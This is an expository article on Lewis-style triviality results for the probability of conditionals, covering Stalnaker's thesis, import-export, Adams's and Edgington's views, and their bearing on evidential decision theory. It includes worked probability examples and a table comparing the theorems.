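# Triviality results for conditionals and agents that decide by conditional probability

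## Conditional probability, conditionals and the evidential rule of choice

Triviality results are theorems about conditionals, sentences of the form "if A, then C". They show that the probability of a conditional cannot in general equal the conditional probability of C given A, though the two seem equal in everyday cases. The philosopher David Lewis published the first of these theorems in 1976. Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* (1965), is a theory of rational choice based entirely on conditional probabilities. For each available act, an agent that follows EDT estimates how well things will probably go given that it performs that act, and it chooses the act with the highest estimate. Whether the triviality results are a problem for such an agent depends on how conditional probabilities relate to conditionals.

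### Credence and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credences obey the axioms of probability. In simple cases, this means that no credence is negative, the credences in all the possibilities add up to 1, and the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

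The conditional probability of C given A is a ratio of two ordinary credences:

P(C|A) = P(A and C) / P(A), provided that P(A) is above zero.

With a fair die, the probability of "two" given "even" is 1/6 divided by 1/2, which is 1/3. We can get the same number without the formula by setting the credence in each odd face to 0, then scaling up the three even faces, which have a credence of 1/6 each, until they sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls these steps zeroing and rescaling, and together they make up conditioning. Rescaling multiplies the credence in every remaining possibility by the same factor because "even" is true in all of them, so it gives no reason to favour one over another.

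Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, used betting to argue that this ratio deserves the name "probability of C given A". A conditional bet on C given A wins if both are true, loses if A is true and C false, and is off if A is false. Suppose a gambler wants to stake $1 on "two", with the bet off if the die lands odd. She can do this with two ordinary bets at fair odds, 50 cents on "odd" and 50 cents on "two". If the die lands odd, she collects $1 and breaks even. If it lands two, she collects $3 and is $2 up. If it lands four or six, she loses her dollar. So she risks $1 to gain $2, which are fair odds for an event with probability 1/3, the value the ratio gives.

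People condition on a proposition both when they learn it and when they only suppose it. Someone who learns only that a die landed even should raise her credence in "two" from 1/6 to 1/3 and keep it there. If she only supposes that it landed even, she does the same calculation but keeps her old credences. An agent that evaluates an act by conditioning on it is supposing, since it has not yet performed the act.

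But conditioning is only one way to suppose something. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) gives the example of an office worker, Alice, and a fire alarm that is prone to false alarms. Alice starts with a credence of 0.005 that there is a fire. If she supposes that the alarm is ringing as if she had just learned it, she conditions, and her credence rises to 0.032 for a fire and to 0.98 for an evacuation of the building. She can also suppose that the alarm had gone off while she holds everything before it fixed, as though a small miracle had set it ringing. Her credence in an evacuation again rises to 0.98, but her credence in a fire stays at 0.005. Conditioning on an event changes beliefs about its causes as well as its effects, and much of the dispute over EDT is about this.

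### Three kinds of conditional

Alice's two ways of supposing correspond roughly to two kinds of English sentence. An indicative conditional, A → C, concerns what is true if A is true: "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did." A counterfactual, A > C, concerns what would be true if A were true: "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Anyone who knows that Kennedy was murdered accepts the indicative. Accepting the counterfactual requires a further belief, such as that a second gunman was standing by. The philosopher Ernest Adams used this pair in 1970 to show that the two kinds differ.

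Logic textbooks use a simpler conditional, the material conditional, which is the proposition "not A, or C". It is true whenever A is false, so "If she touched the wire, she got a shock", read materially, is true of everyone who did not touch the wire, even if the wire was dead.

That does little harm in mathematics, but it does a good deal in matters where people are unsure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) has the case of Sue, who is 90% likely not to get a certain job offer, and only 10% likely to decline it if it comes. Most people would put "if they offer Sue the job, she will decline" at 10%. The material conditional has a probability of 91%, nearly all of it from the cases where no offer arrives. In general the material conditional exceeds the conditional probability by

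P(not A) × P(not C|A),

so the mismatch is worst where A is unlikely and C is unlikely given A. The best-known defence of the material reading, from the British philosopher H. P. Grice, is that such a conditional is true but misleading to assert, in the way that "he is in the pub or the library" misleads when the speaker knows he is in the pub. The defence works for "or". It works much less well for "if", because the trouble arises before anyone speaks: a person can privately think that Sue will get no offer and also disbelieve that she will decline if she gets one, and there is nothing confused about her.

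### The Ramsey test and Stalnaker's thesis

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, had described a better way to judge conditionals in 1929. He wrote that two people who argue over "if p, will q?" while both are in doubt about p are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge". They then debate q on that basis, and each decides how strongly to believe q on the supposition that p. In what is now called the Ramsey test, you judge "if A, C" by adding A to your beliefs and seeing what you then think of C. For someone with credences, adding A means conditioning on A.

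The test is a procedure, and it leaves open what sort of thing a conditional is. Stalnaker took a further step. He treated "if A, C" as a proposition in its own right, which has a probability as "it will rain" has one, and he required that probability to match the result of the test. In its usual form for indicatives, Stalnaker's thesis is

P(A → C) = P(C|A), whenever P(A) is above zero.

Stalnaker's own example was that the probability of "if Nixon is nominated then Johnson will win" should be the probability that Johnson will win on the condition that Nixon is nominated. (Philosophers also call the thesis "Adams' thesis" or "the Equation".) He also had a theoretical motive. There was little agreement about the logic of "if", but probability theory was well established. The thesis let him use probability theory to support a logic for conditionals, and his paper derives a set of axioms that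 way.

The appeal of the thesis is easiest to see with the die. How probable is it that if the die lands even, it lands on two? Boylan and Mandelkern, in *Probability and triviality*, take 1/3 to be the natural answer, and it is hard to interpret the question in a way that makes another answer right. The material conditional, "it does not land even, or it lands on two", is true on one, two, three and five, so its probability is 2/3. Boylan and Mandelkern also describe a fair coin that had an even chance of being flipped at noon. The probability of "If it was flipped, it landed heads" seems to be 1/2, which is the conditional probability, while the probability of the material conditional is 3/4.

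Two further tests support using conditional probability to measure how far to believe an "if" sentence. In the first, you know only that at least one of two balls in a bag, x and y, is red. You should then be certain that if x isn't red, y is, and the conditional probability is 1. The second is Sue's case, which requires that a person who thinks A unlikely be free to reject "if A, C". Conditional probability passes both tests, but the material conditional passes only the first. A stricter conditional, which can be false in some cases where A is false, handles Sue's case well enough but fails the first test, because knowing that at least one ball is red no longer guarantees that the conditional is true.

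This success should raise some suspicion. If weaker and stronger propositions each fail one of the tests, it is unclear which proposition could go on the left-hand side of Stalnaker's equation, and Lewis proved that no proposition can satisfy the equation for every probability function. But the intuitions about dice and coins persist after one has seen the proof, so people still try to rescue some version of the thesis.

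### The evidential rule of choice

Jeffrey's theory of choice uses the same conditional probabilities for another purpose. In it an act is a proposition like any other. "I study tonight" belongs with "it rains tonight", and the agent has a credence in each and sets a value on each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, all that picks out an act is that the agent has the power to make it true, so that the agent looks at its own options rather as a third person would. The value of an act A is

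V(A) = sum over S of P(S|A) × V(A and S),

where the states S are mutually exclusive and between them cover every possibility. EDT is the rule to choose the act with the highest V.

Take a student who can either study for an exam or go to a party. Her credence that she will study is 0.5. She is 90% confident of passing given that she studies, and 30% confident given that she parties. The ratio formula, run backwards, then fixes her credence in each combination:

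| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | value 10, credence 0.45 | value 0, credence 0.05 |
| Party | value 12, credence 0.15 | value 2, credence 0.35 |

Jeffrey's formula gives

V(study) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

V(party) = 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5

so by the evidential rule she should study. Yet partying is worth 2 more than studying if she passes, and 2 more if she fails. She might reason that she will either pass or fail, that she is better off at the party in both cases, and that she should therefore go. Students who argue like this are a stock example of how such reasoning goes wrong; they appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* and, with other numbers, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. The mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whatever she does. Her overall credence in passing is 0.6, and if she used that figure for both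 acts, studying would score 6 and partying 8. Conditioning on each act in turn puts the difference that studying makes back into the sum. Causal decision theory, the rival rule that ranks acts by their expected effects, also favours studying here, on the natural assumption that studying really does help her pass.

The student can also apply the formula to things other than acts, such as "I pass" (10.5) or her whole situation before she decides (7). Learning that she is going to study would be good news, since it would raise the value from 7 to 9, while learning that she is going to the party would lower it to 5. This is why V is often called "news value". A textbook chapter also titled *Decision Theory* explains the term with a sports fan who works out whether to hope that an injured player will play. The fan can't influence this, but his calculation has the same form as the student's.

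Her credence of 0.5 that she will study doesn't affect the comparison between the acts. If she were 80% sure of studying and her conditional probabilities stayed the same, V(study) would still be 9 and V(party) still 5.

When people read the formula aloud, they nearly always use the word "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the student begins with "the probability of passing if one studies", and only afterwards takes up a "handy suggestion" from probability theory, which is to read that phrase as a conditional probability. The phrase is ambiguous. It can mean the probability of passing on the supposition that she studies, which is a ratio involving two propositions, or the probability of the single proposition that she passes if she studies. Under Stalnaker's thesis the two readings always give the same number, so nobody needs to choose between them. Without the thesis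 they can differ, and the difference can change what she should do. Suppose she weighted her outcomes by the probabilities of material conditionals. "If I party, I pass" would get 0.65 and "if I party, I fail" would get 0.85, which add up to 1.5, and both acts would score 9.5.

Jeffrey's formula, as he wrote it, contains only the ratio. It includes no conditional sentence, and Jeffrey did not need the agent to have any opinion about conditionals, which is a strong reason to expect that the triviality results do not affect it. But a deliberating agent would ordinarily have such opinions. A student who settles down to her books presumably believes that if she studies she will pass, and believes it about as strongly as she expects to pass given that she studies. *Conditionals and the Logic of Decision*, which extends Jeffrey's theory to cover attitudes to indicative conditionals, even derives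 the equation between these two degrees of belief, informally, from Jeffrey's notion of value and some weak constraints on preference. An agent who uses the formula and also has beliefs about conditionals therefore seems to be under pressure to accept the equation that Lewis refuted. This raises the question of whether his theorem about conditionals has any consequences for Jeffrey's rule of choice.

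## Why the probability of a conditional cannot always be the conditional probability

It is easy to say how probable "if it landed even, it landed on two" should be for one agent and one roll of a die. But Lewis proved in 1976 that no single proposition can have the right probability for every rational agent, and for the same agent before and after she learns something. Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Lewis himself had once suggested identifying conditional probabilities with the probabilities of conditionals.

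### Lewis's proof of 1976

Take an agent who is unsure whether C is true, and who gives some credence to "A and C" and some to "A and not-C". By the law of total probability, her credence in any proposition is a weighted average of her credence in it given C and her credence in it given not-C, where the weights are P(C) and P(not-C). For the proposition A → C this means

(1) P(A → C) = P(A → C | C) × P(C) + P(A → C | not-C) × P(not-C)

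The term P(A → C | C) is the credence she would have in the conditional after learning C and nothing else. Write P_C for all her credences at that later point. If Stalnaker's thesis holds for those credences too, then

(2) P(A → C | C) = P_C(A → C) = P_C(C|A) = 1

because someone who is certain of C is also certain of C given A. If she learns not-C instead, the same reasoning gives

(3) P(A → C | not-C) = P_not-C(A → C) = P_not-C(C|A) = 0

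Putting (2) and (3) into (1) leaves

(4) P(A → C) = 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not-C) = P(C)

and since the thesis also holds for her original credences,

(5) P(C|A) = P(C)

So A can make no difference to the probability of C. On the die, with "even" for A and "two" for C, the probability of "two" given "even", which is 1/3, would have to equal the probability of "two", which is 1/6. Vandenburgh (2020), in *Triviality Results, Conditional Probability, and Restrictor Conditionals*, gets the same two numbers from "odd" and "three". The result is just as implausible for everyday conditionals. Boylan and Mandelkern use the example "If the car crashes, the airbag will go off". For most cars on most days, this conditional is very probable, but it is very improbable that the airbag will go off.

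The few agents who satisfy line 5 are the "trivial" cases. Suppose an agent thinks that any of three horses, Ash, Birch and Cedar, might win a race. Let C be "Ash wins" and A be "Ash or Birch wins". Then P(C|A) is P(Ash) divided by P(Ash) + P(Birch). Because Cedar might win, that sum is less than 1, so P(C|A) is greater than P(C). Anyone who leaves open three incompatible possibilities therefore violates line 5, so the thesis holds only for agents who never leave open more than two.

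The proof has four premises:

- A → C is one fixed proposition, the same before and after the agent learns something.
- The proposition is either true or false in every possibility, so her credence in it splits cleanly into a part where C is true and a part where C is false. Line 1 depends on this.
- The thesis holds for all rational credences. The proof uses it three times, on P, P_C and P_not-C.
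- Rational credences are closed under conditioning, meaning that if P is rational, then so are P_C and P_not-C.

Philosophers have denied each of these. Vandenburgh, for example, rejects line 1 for conditionals, and others let the proposition vary with the speaker's evidence. A reply that blocks Lewis's original proof may not block one with weaker premises, which is why many people, including Lewis, kept looking for more proofs.

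### Weaker assumptions about learning

Closure under conditioning is a natural premise to question. In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, Lewis (1986) concedes that he had assumed too much closure. His first proof conditions once on C and once on not-C, but what people learn tends to be specific, and the negation of something specific is unspecific. For example, a person can see that a die landed on two, but it is hard to think of an experience from which she would learn only that it did not land on two.

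So Lewis supposed instead that the things she might learn form a finite list of alternatives C, D, E and so on, exactly one of which is true, like the possible readings of a thermometer. By the law of total probability, P(A → C) is then the sum, over the whole list, of her credence in A → C given each item multiplied by her credence in that item. If A is compatible with every item, the thesis makes her credence in A → C equal to 1 given C and 0 given any other item, since D, E and the rest exclude C. The sum is therefore P(C) again. Lewis thought the list would always be finite, because people can tell only a limited number of things apart.

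A more radical objection is that nobody should condition on evidence at all. Conditioning makes the agent certain of what she has learned, so she would bet at any odds that she hasn't misread it. It also makes the certainty permanent, because no later conditioning can raise a probability from zero. Lewis held that an ideally rational agent would condition anyway, because it never misreads its evidence and so needs no insurance against doing so. For ordinary people he accepted the objection and turned to Jeffrey's rule, which doesn't require certainty. Someone who looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green (C) without becoming certain. On Jeffrey's rule, the experience raises her credence in C by some amount x, while her credences given C and given not-C stay the same.

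Under this rule, her credence in any proposition, including A → C, follows a straight line as x grows. A conditional probability is a ratio whose top and bottom both change, so in general it follows a curve. Suppose a glimpse of the die raises her credence in "two" from 1/6 to 1/3, and a slightly better glimpse would have raised it to 1/2, with the other five faces always equally likely. The probability of "two" given "even" goes from 0.333 to 0.556 to 0.714, whereas a straight line would have a middle value of 0.524. Lewis proved that if A has different nonzero probabilities given C and given not-C, no proposition's probability can equal the ratio over a range of values of x, so the thesis fails even without certainty.

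Wayne Davis suggested to Lewis in discussion that, if the thesis is compelling enough, the theorems instead count against every form of updating that conflicts with it. Lewis replied that the compelling thing is the habit of judging "if" sentences by conditional probability, and that the thesis is only one explanation of the habit. That seems right. Davis's alternative also has a major drawback, because an agent who kept the thesis by giving up both conditioning and Jeffrey's rule would need some other way to learn from experience.

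Some proofs require the agent to learn only one thing. In one that Boylan and Mandelkern present, she learns something about the conditional itself. Suppose she obeys the thesis and so believes "if it landed even, it landed on two" to degree 1/3. Half of that, 1/6, comes from rolls of two, so the other 1/6 must come from odd rolls. She now learns that either the die landed even or the conditional is true. This rules out the odd rolls on which the conditional is false, which had a probability of 1/3. Her credence in the conditional rises to 1/3 divided by 2/3, or 1/2. But every even roll is still possible, so her probability for "two" given "even" is still 1/3. Although this would be a strange thing to learn, an agent could suppose it in the ordinary way.

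In 2011, Alan Hájek extended the argument against the thesis to a whole class of rules for revising credences, which he called "bold and moderate" and which includes conditioning. He proved that no operator, conditional-like or not, keeps the thesis true through all the revisions that such a rule permits. Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz (2024), in *A Misleading Triviality Argument in the Theory of Conditionals*, object that the revisions he uses can leave an agent who thinks A possible and C impossible with some credence in A → C. This is like knowing that a die has no six on it and still giving some credence to "if it landed even, it landed on six". They conclude that the revised credences were never rational, and that an agent who has beliefs about conditionals must be careful even with conditioning. This is a better-motivated way of denying closure than Davis's, since it does not restrict updating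 on plain facts. It does not apply to proofs that involve no updating.

### Counting the available probabilities

In 1989 Hájek published a proof that concerns one agent at one moment. Suppose there are three equally likely worlds, w1, w2 and w3, where a world is a complete way things might be. A proposition is true in none, one, two or all three of them, so its probability is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. But the probability of w1 given "w1 or w2" is 1/2. No proposition has that probability, so no proposition can be the conditional "if w1 or w2, then w1", whatever "if" means.

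The same thing happens with any larger number N of equally likely worlds. Every proposition's probability is a multiple of 1/N, but the probability of w1 given that w2 is not actual is 1/(N − 1), which lies strictly between 1/N and 2/N whenever N is 3 or more. For the die, "if it didn't land on six, it landed on five" should have a probability of 1/5, but the nearest probabilities a proposition can have are 1/6 and 2/6. Hájek's theorem also covers worlds that are not equally likely. As Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz state it, any non-trivial probability function with finitely many values has more distinct conditional probabilities than unconditional ones.

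For some conditionals, there is a proposition whose probability equals the conditional probability. When a fair die is rolled, "if it landed even, it landed on two" should have a probability of 1/3, be true on two, and be false on four and six. "It landed on one or two" meets these requirements. But so do "it landed on two or three" and "it landed on two or five", and nothing about the conditional gives a reason to choose any of these propositions over the others.

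The obvious remedy is to use finer-grained worlds. Wójtowicz and Wójtowicz likewise conclude that the six faces of the die are the wrong set of possibilities for representing conditionals. Tenability results construct suitable larger sets, but only for a restricted version of the thesis that the probability of a conditional is the conditional probability. The counting argument is decisive only against the view that an agent's ordinary, factual possibilities are enough to represent conditionals.

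Other defenders of the equation say that the conditional probability measures how assertible a conditional is, rather than how probable it is to be true. In *The Fall of "Adams' Thesis"?*, Hájek uses one of his older triviality results against this version as well, so restating the equation in terms of assertibility is not enough by itself to escape the theorems.

### Conditionals inside conditionals

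Suppose now that the agent has as many worlds as she likes. Suppose also that when A is true, A → C is true exactly when C is. This is a modest assumption: if the die did land even, then "if it landed even, it landed on two" is right if it landed on two and wrong otherwise. The probability of "A and C" is then the same as the probability of "A and (A → C)", and dividing both by P(A) turns the thesis into

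P(A → C) = P(A → C | A)

In other words, the conditional must be probabilistically independent of its own antecedent. Stalnaker noticed this himself, and according to Boylan and Mandelkern, it made him wonder why anyone should expect the thesis to hold in general.

He then refuted the unrestricted thesis in a letter to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen that appeared in 1976. On Stalnaker's account of "if", A → C is true at a world when C is true at the closest world where A is true, and each world is closest to itself. His argument needs an antecedent that contains a conditional, and it is easiest to follow with the die. Let E be the proposition

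"It landed even, or it is not the case that if it landed even, it landed on two."

E is false only when the die landed odd and the inner conditional is true, which, as before, has probability 1/6. So P(E) is 5/6. E is true whenever the die landed on four or six, so the thesis gives "if E, it landed on four or six" a probability of 1/3 divided by 5/6, which is 2/5.

Stalnaker's account gives the conditional a different probability. Where E is true, the conditional is true just when the die landed on four or six, which contributes 1/3. Where E is false, the inner conditional is true, so the closest even world is one where the die landed on two. Every even world is an E-world, so the closest E-world is either that world or a closer odd one. The die doesn't land on four or six in either, so the conditional is false. Its total probability is therefore 1/3, not 2/5. This mismatch arises within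 a single set of credences, without the agent learning anything. Boylan and Mandelkern, in *Triviality and Tenability*, conclude from results like this that, even for a single probability function, the thesis can hold only for antecedents that contain no conditionals.

Hájek and Ned Hall found a shorter argument in 1994 that does not rely on closeness between worlds. By the thesis, "if the die landed odd or on two, it landed odd" has a probability of 3/4. But given that the die landed even, the conditional should have a probability of 0, since "odd" is then impossible while "odd or two" is not. Its overall probability can therefore be at most 1/2, the probability of an odd roll. One way to justify the 0 is to apply the thesis to the credences the agent would have after conditioning on "even". Another way, which doesn't involve learning, works if the thesis also covers the nested sentence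 "if it landed even, then if it landed odd or on two, it landed odd". This sentence seems to mean no more than "if it landed on two, it landed odd", which certainly has a probability of 0.

An election example shows the same conflict with nested conditionals. Suppose that in the 1980 American presidential race, Reagan has a 70% chance of winning, the Democrat Carter 25%, and Anderson, the other Republican in the example, 5%. "If a Republican wins, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will" seems certain. By the thesis, the inner conditional, "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will", has a probability of 0.05 divided by 0.30, or 1/6. A Republican victory has a probability of 0.75, so the probability of the inner conditional given such a victory is at most 1/6 divided by 0.75, or about 0.22, which is far from certainty. People seem to judge the whole sentence as though it were "if a Republican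 wins and Reagan doesn't, Anderson will".

### Gibbard's collapse and the import-export rule

That judgment relies on import-export, the rule that "if A, then if B, C" is equivalent to "if A and B, then C". In 1981 the American philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this rule causes a problem even without probabilities when it is combined with two others that are hard to deny. The first is modus ponens, by which A and A → C together entail C, so A → C entails the material conditional "not A, or C". The second is that if A logically entails C, then A → C is a logical truth.

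Modus ponens shows that A → C is at least as strong as the material conditional. To show that it is no stronger, suppose that "not A, or C" is true. There are two cases.

1. Suppose A is false. The contradiction "not A and A" entails everything, including C, so "if not A and A, then C" is a logical truth. By import-export, so is "if not A, then if A, C". Since not-A is true, modus ponens gives "if A, C".
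2. Suppose C is true. "C and A" entails C, so "if C and A, then C" is a logical truth, and by import-export so is "if C, then if A, C". Since C is true, modus ponens again gives "if A, C".

So the two conditionals are equivalent, and "If Patch is a rabbit, then she is a rodent" is true of any Patch that is not a rabbit. Khoo and Mandelkern, who use this example in *Triviality Results and the Relationship between Logical and Natural Languages*, add that its negation is a worse problem for the material reading. Everyone can accept "It is not the case that if Patch is a rabbit, then she is a rodent" without knowing what animal Patch is, but if "if" is material, that sentence entails that Patch is a rabbit. The usual defence of the material reading, that some true conditionals are misleading to assert, does not help here, because the speaker asserts the negation rather than the conditional itself.

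Gibbard's conclusion also refutes the thesis. If "if" is material, the probability of "if A, C" equals the probability of C given A only for an agent who is certain of A or certain of C given A, and is higher for any other agent.

Nested conditionals like the one about Anderson already give some reason to limit modus ponens, and some theorists responded that way, but Branden Fitelson's results make this response much less attractive. He drops modus ponens from the assumptions and starts from a very weak background theory of the conditional. He then shows that import-export, even when restricted to logical truths, is equivalent to the collapse of the indicative conditional into a "logical" conditional that is even weaker than the material one. In *Two New(ish) Triviality Results for Indicative Conditionals* (2016), he pairs this result with a probabilistic theorem that also rests on import-export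 and a weak background theory, and he describes both as odd consequences of import-export.

Lewis's proof also involves import-export. If the thesis still holds after conditioning, then the probability of "if A, then if B, C" is the probability that "if B, C" would have after the agent learned A. This equals the probability of C given "A and B", which, by the thesis, is also the probability of "if A and B, then C". Lines 2 and 3 of the proof are instances of this equality. They make "if C, then if A, C" certain and "if not C, then if A, C" certainly false. Anyone who wants to keep Lewis's other premises therefore has a good reason to look for counterexamples to import-export.

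Counterexamples to the equivalence of "if A, then if B, C" and "if A and B, then C" are hard to find. One proposed counterexample involves a match that will probably not light if someone strikes it, but is about to land in a campfire. "If the match will ignite, then it will ignite if struck" looks doubtful, while "if the match is struck and it will ignite, then it will ignite" is trivially true. Khoo and Mandelkern reply that "will ignite" changes meaning between the two sentences, from being the kind of match that lights to lighting at a particular time, and that the difference disappears if the meaning stays the same. The experimental evidence is mixed. In one study that Vandenburgh cites, people gave the two forms different probabilities, but in a later study that relied less on everyday background knowledge, they gave them similar ones.

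Khoo and Mandelkern give their own counterexample. Bob is bad at judging the weather, so he often carries an umbrella when it is dry and almost never when it rains. Joe says, "If Bob brought his umbrella to work, then it's raining out", which is probably false. Sue overhears him and says, "If it's raining out, then what Joe said is true." Her remark seems no more likely to be true than Joe's. Yet import-export should make it equivalent to "if it's raining and Bob brought his umbrella, it's raining", which cannot be false.

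Their explanation is that "if it's raining" changes how a hearer interprets any "if" that follows. In "if it's raining, then if Bob brought his umbrella, it's raining", the hearer considers only rainy possibilities when he reaches the inner conditional, so the sentence is trivially true. Sue avoids the shift by referring to a proposition that Joe already expressed. So import-export can hold for English sentences and still fail for the fixed propositions in the theorems. The example assumes that Sue's phrase "what Joe said" refers to the same proposition Joe expressed, which someone could dispute, but it is the most natural reading. The shift also explains why import-export looked so secure, since everyone had tested it on sentences where the shift occurs. Mandelkern, in separate work, gives another reason to reject import-export. A wide range of theories fail to make "if p, then p" a logical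 truth, and he traces this failure to import-export.

This response keeps the logic of "if" but weakens Stalnaker's thesis as Lewis understood it. If the proposition that an "if" sentence expresses depends on what the hearer is already supposing, then an agent may believe a different conditional after learning C than she did before, and line 2 of Lewis's proof no longer follows.

### "Might", "probably" and "better"

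*General Dynamic Triviality Theorems* (Russell and Hawthorne 2015) shows that Lewis's argument also works on words other than "if". It starts with a shorter version of his proof, which concerns an agent who thinks that A might be true and C false. If she supposes not-C, then C has probability 0 and A does not, so the probability of C given A is 0. By the thesis, the conditional "if A, C" then has probability 0 as well. So before she supposed anything, she gave no credence to the conditional being true while C was false. This means that, for her, "if A, C" implies C. But someone who learns that Andrew is happy if he's at the talk should not conclude that he is happy, because he may be at home and miserable.

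Richard Bradley had reached a similar conclusion in 2000 from a consequence of the thesis. This consequence, which he called preservation, says that an agent who is certain that C is false but leaves A open must be certain that A → C is false. Bradley showed that preservation can hold for all rational credences only if A or the conditional entails C. Preservation does not involve any exact number, so the problem cannot be that the thesis is slightly too precise.

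Lewis had suggested two ways in which someone who denies that conditionals are true or false might stop his proofs. Such a person could refuse to join conditionals to other sentences with "and", or could limit the rule for adding probabilities. Russell and Hawthorne point out that their short proof adds no probabilities and never puts "and" next to a conditional. They then remove the numbers as well. In their final version an agent has a state of mind, to which she can add suppositions, and some suppositions lead to absurdity, in which case the state rules them out. They need only two assumptions about suppositions:

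- Supposing not-A and then A leads to absurdity.
- The order in which the agent makes her suppositions does not matter.

The thesis can be weakened to the claim that a state rules out "if A, C" exactly when the state together with A rules out C. Even this weaker claim makes every conditional that is open to doubt imply its consequent. Russell and Hawthorne speak of supposing rather than learning because some propositions, such as "it is raining and I never learn it", can be supposed but not learned.

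So little is left in the proof that it is easy to apply it to other words. It seems that anyone who supposes that it might rain should not, on that supposition, rule out rain. Now imagine someone who supposes that it won't rain. If "it might rain" were compatible with that, she could suppose it too, and she would then be supposing that it might rain while ruling out rain. So "it might rain" must be incompatible with "it won't rain", which means that it implies rain. By the same argument, the principle that one should be more confident of A than of not-A, given "probably A", makes "probably A" imply A. The principle that one's credence in A, given that the probability of A is x, should be x has an even worse consequence, since it makes "the probability of rain is 10%" imply rain.

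Claims about value run into a related problem. If someone learns that A is better than B, it seems that A should be better news to her than B. Let A be that she will receive a million dollars and B that she will have a pleasant lunch, and let her suppose that both are true. Neither is news any more. Each has the same value for her as the situation she already takes herself to be in, and if she adds the supposition that A is better than B, it makes no difference to this. So the principle has the absurd consequence that she cannot get both the money and the lunch if the money is better. By similar reasoning, if it is good news that something is good, then nothing good can be true. (Lewis proved related theorems about desire and belief.)

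These extensions suggest that the problem may not be specific to "if". A repair that depends on a special feature of conditionals will not fix the principles about "might", "probably" and "better". Russell and Hawthorne instead consider theories in which the order of suppositions matters. This is a serious drawback for anyone who updates by conditioning, where order never matters.

The table sets out what each theorem assumes and what it rules out. "The thesis" is Stalnaker's thesis.

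| Theorem | Premises | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, 1976 | A fixed proposition that is true or false; the thesis for all rational credences; closure under conditioning | The thesis for anyone who leaves open three incompatible possibilities |
| Lewis, 1986, finite evidence | As in 1976, but with conditioning only on a finite list of possible evidence | The reply that not-C is too unspecific to learn |
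| Lewis, 1986, uncertain evidence | As in 1976, but with Jeffrey's rule in place of conditioning | The reply that nobody should become certain of evidence |
| Single update, in Boylan and Mandelkern | The thesis before and after learning "A, or A → C"; when A is true, A → C is true exactly when C is | The thesis surviving even one such update |
| Hájek, 1989 | One probability function with finitely many values, not trivial | A proposition to match every conditional probability |
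| Hájek, 2011 | Revision by any "bold and moderate" rule | Any operator that satisfies the thesis through all such revisions |
| Stalnaker, 1976 | One probability function; truth at the closest world where A is true | The thesis for antecedents that contain conditionals |
| Hájek and Hall, 1994 | The thesis before and after learning A, or the thesis for nested conditionals plus import-export | The thesis for any A and B where "A and B", "A and not-B" and "not-A" are all possible |
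| Gibbard, 1981 | Import-export; modus ponens; A → C is a logical truth whenever A entails C | Any conditional stronger than the material conditional |
| Fitelson | Import-export and a weak background theory, without modus ponens | Escaping the collapse by limiting modus ponens |
| Bradley, 2000 | Preservation for all rational credences; any consistent proposition can have probability 1 | A conditional where neither it nor A entails C |
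| Russell and Hawthorne | Supposing not-A and then A is absurd; the order of suppositions does not matter; for value claims, repeating a supposition changes nothing | Non-numerical forms of the thesis, and parallel principles for "might", "probably" and "better" |

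## Replies that deny a conditional is simply true or false

Lewis's proof starts by splitting an agent's credence in "if A, C" into a part where C is true and a part where C is false. This assumes that the conditional is a proposition, true or false in every possibility. Some philosophers give up that assumption to keep the claim that the probability of "if A, C" is the conditional probability of C given A. *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals* (Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues, 2019) cites experiments that support keeping this claim, in which people's probabilities for conditionals tended to match the conditional probabilities. The match may fail when A does not make C more likely, though psychologists disagree about how much that matters.

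### Acceptability without truth

The American philosopher Ernest Adams developed the most radical of these views from 1965 onwards. He held that people accept "if A, C" to a degree equal to P(C|A), but that the sentence is neither true nor false. Mura (2021), in *Bypassing Lewis' Triviality Results*, notes that Adams made an exception for conditionals that are equivalent to ordinary sentences.

In *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?*, Dorothy Edgington (1986) aimed to rule out every kind of truth condition for "if". In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, she bases the argument on two tests, Sue's job offer and the balls in the bag. Any proposition that the material conditional entails fails the job offer test, and any other proposition fails the test with the balls. So no proposition can always have the probability P(C|A). The argument does not involve learning or conditioning.

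If Adams and Edgington are right, line 1 of Lewis's proof makes no sense. The law of total probability applies to propositions, and P(C|A) is not the probability of one. The term P(A → C | C) would put one conditional probability inside another, and probability theory has no such expression. Russell and Hawthorne's shorter proof avoids adding probabilities, but it needs an agent who can suppose a conditional. Supposing something normally means supposing that it is true, so it is unclear what supposing a conditional would involve on Adams's view.

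Adams could still say which arguments with "if" are valid. He counted an argument as valid when the uncertainty of its conclusion can never exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, and he took the uncertainty of "if A, C" to be 1 − P(C|A). If a valid argument has two premises that are each 99% certain, its conclusion is therefore at least 98% certain. Modus ponens passes this test for simple conditionals, but chaining conditionals fails it. For example, it may be very likely that if Brown dies before the election, Jones will win, and very likely that if Jones wins, Brown will resign after the election. But it is not at all likely that if Brown dies before the election, he will resign after it.

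The standard objection is that people don't just accept conditionals to some degree. They also deny them, put them inside longer sentences and learn them from others, which is easier to explain if conditionals are propositions. Adams's followers reply by paraphrasing. They read "it's not the case that if it's a pentagon, it has six sides" as "if it's a pentagon, it doesn't have six sides", and they read "if A, then if B, C" as "if A and B, C".

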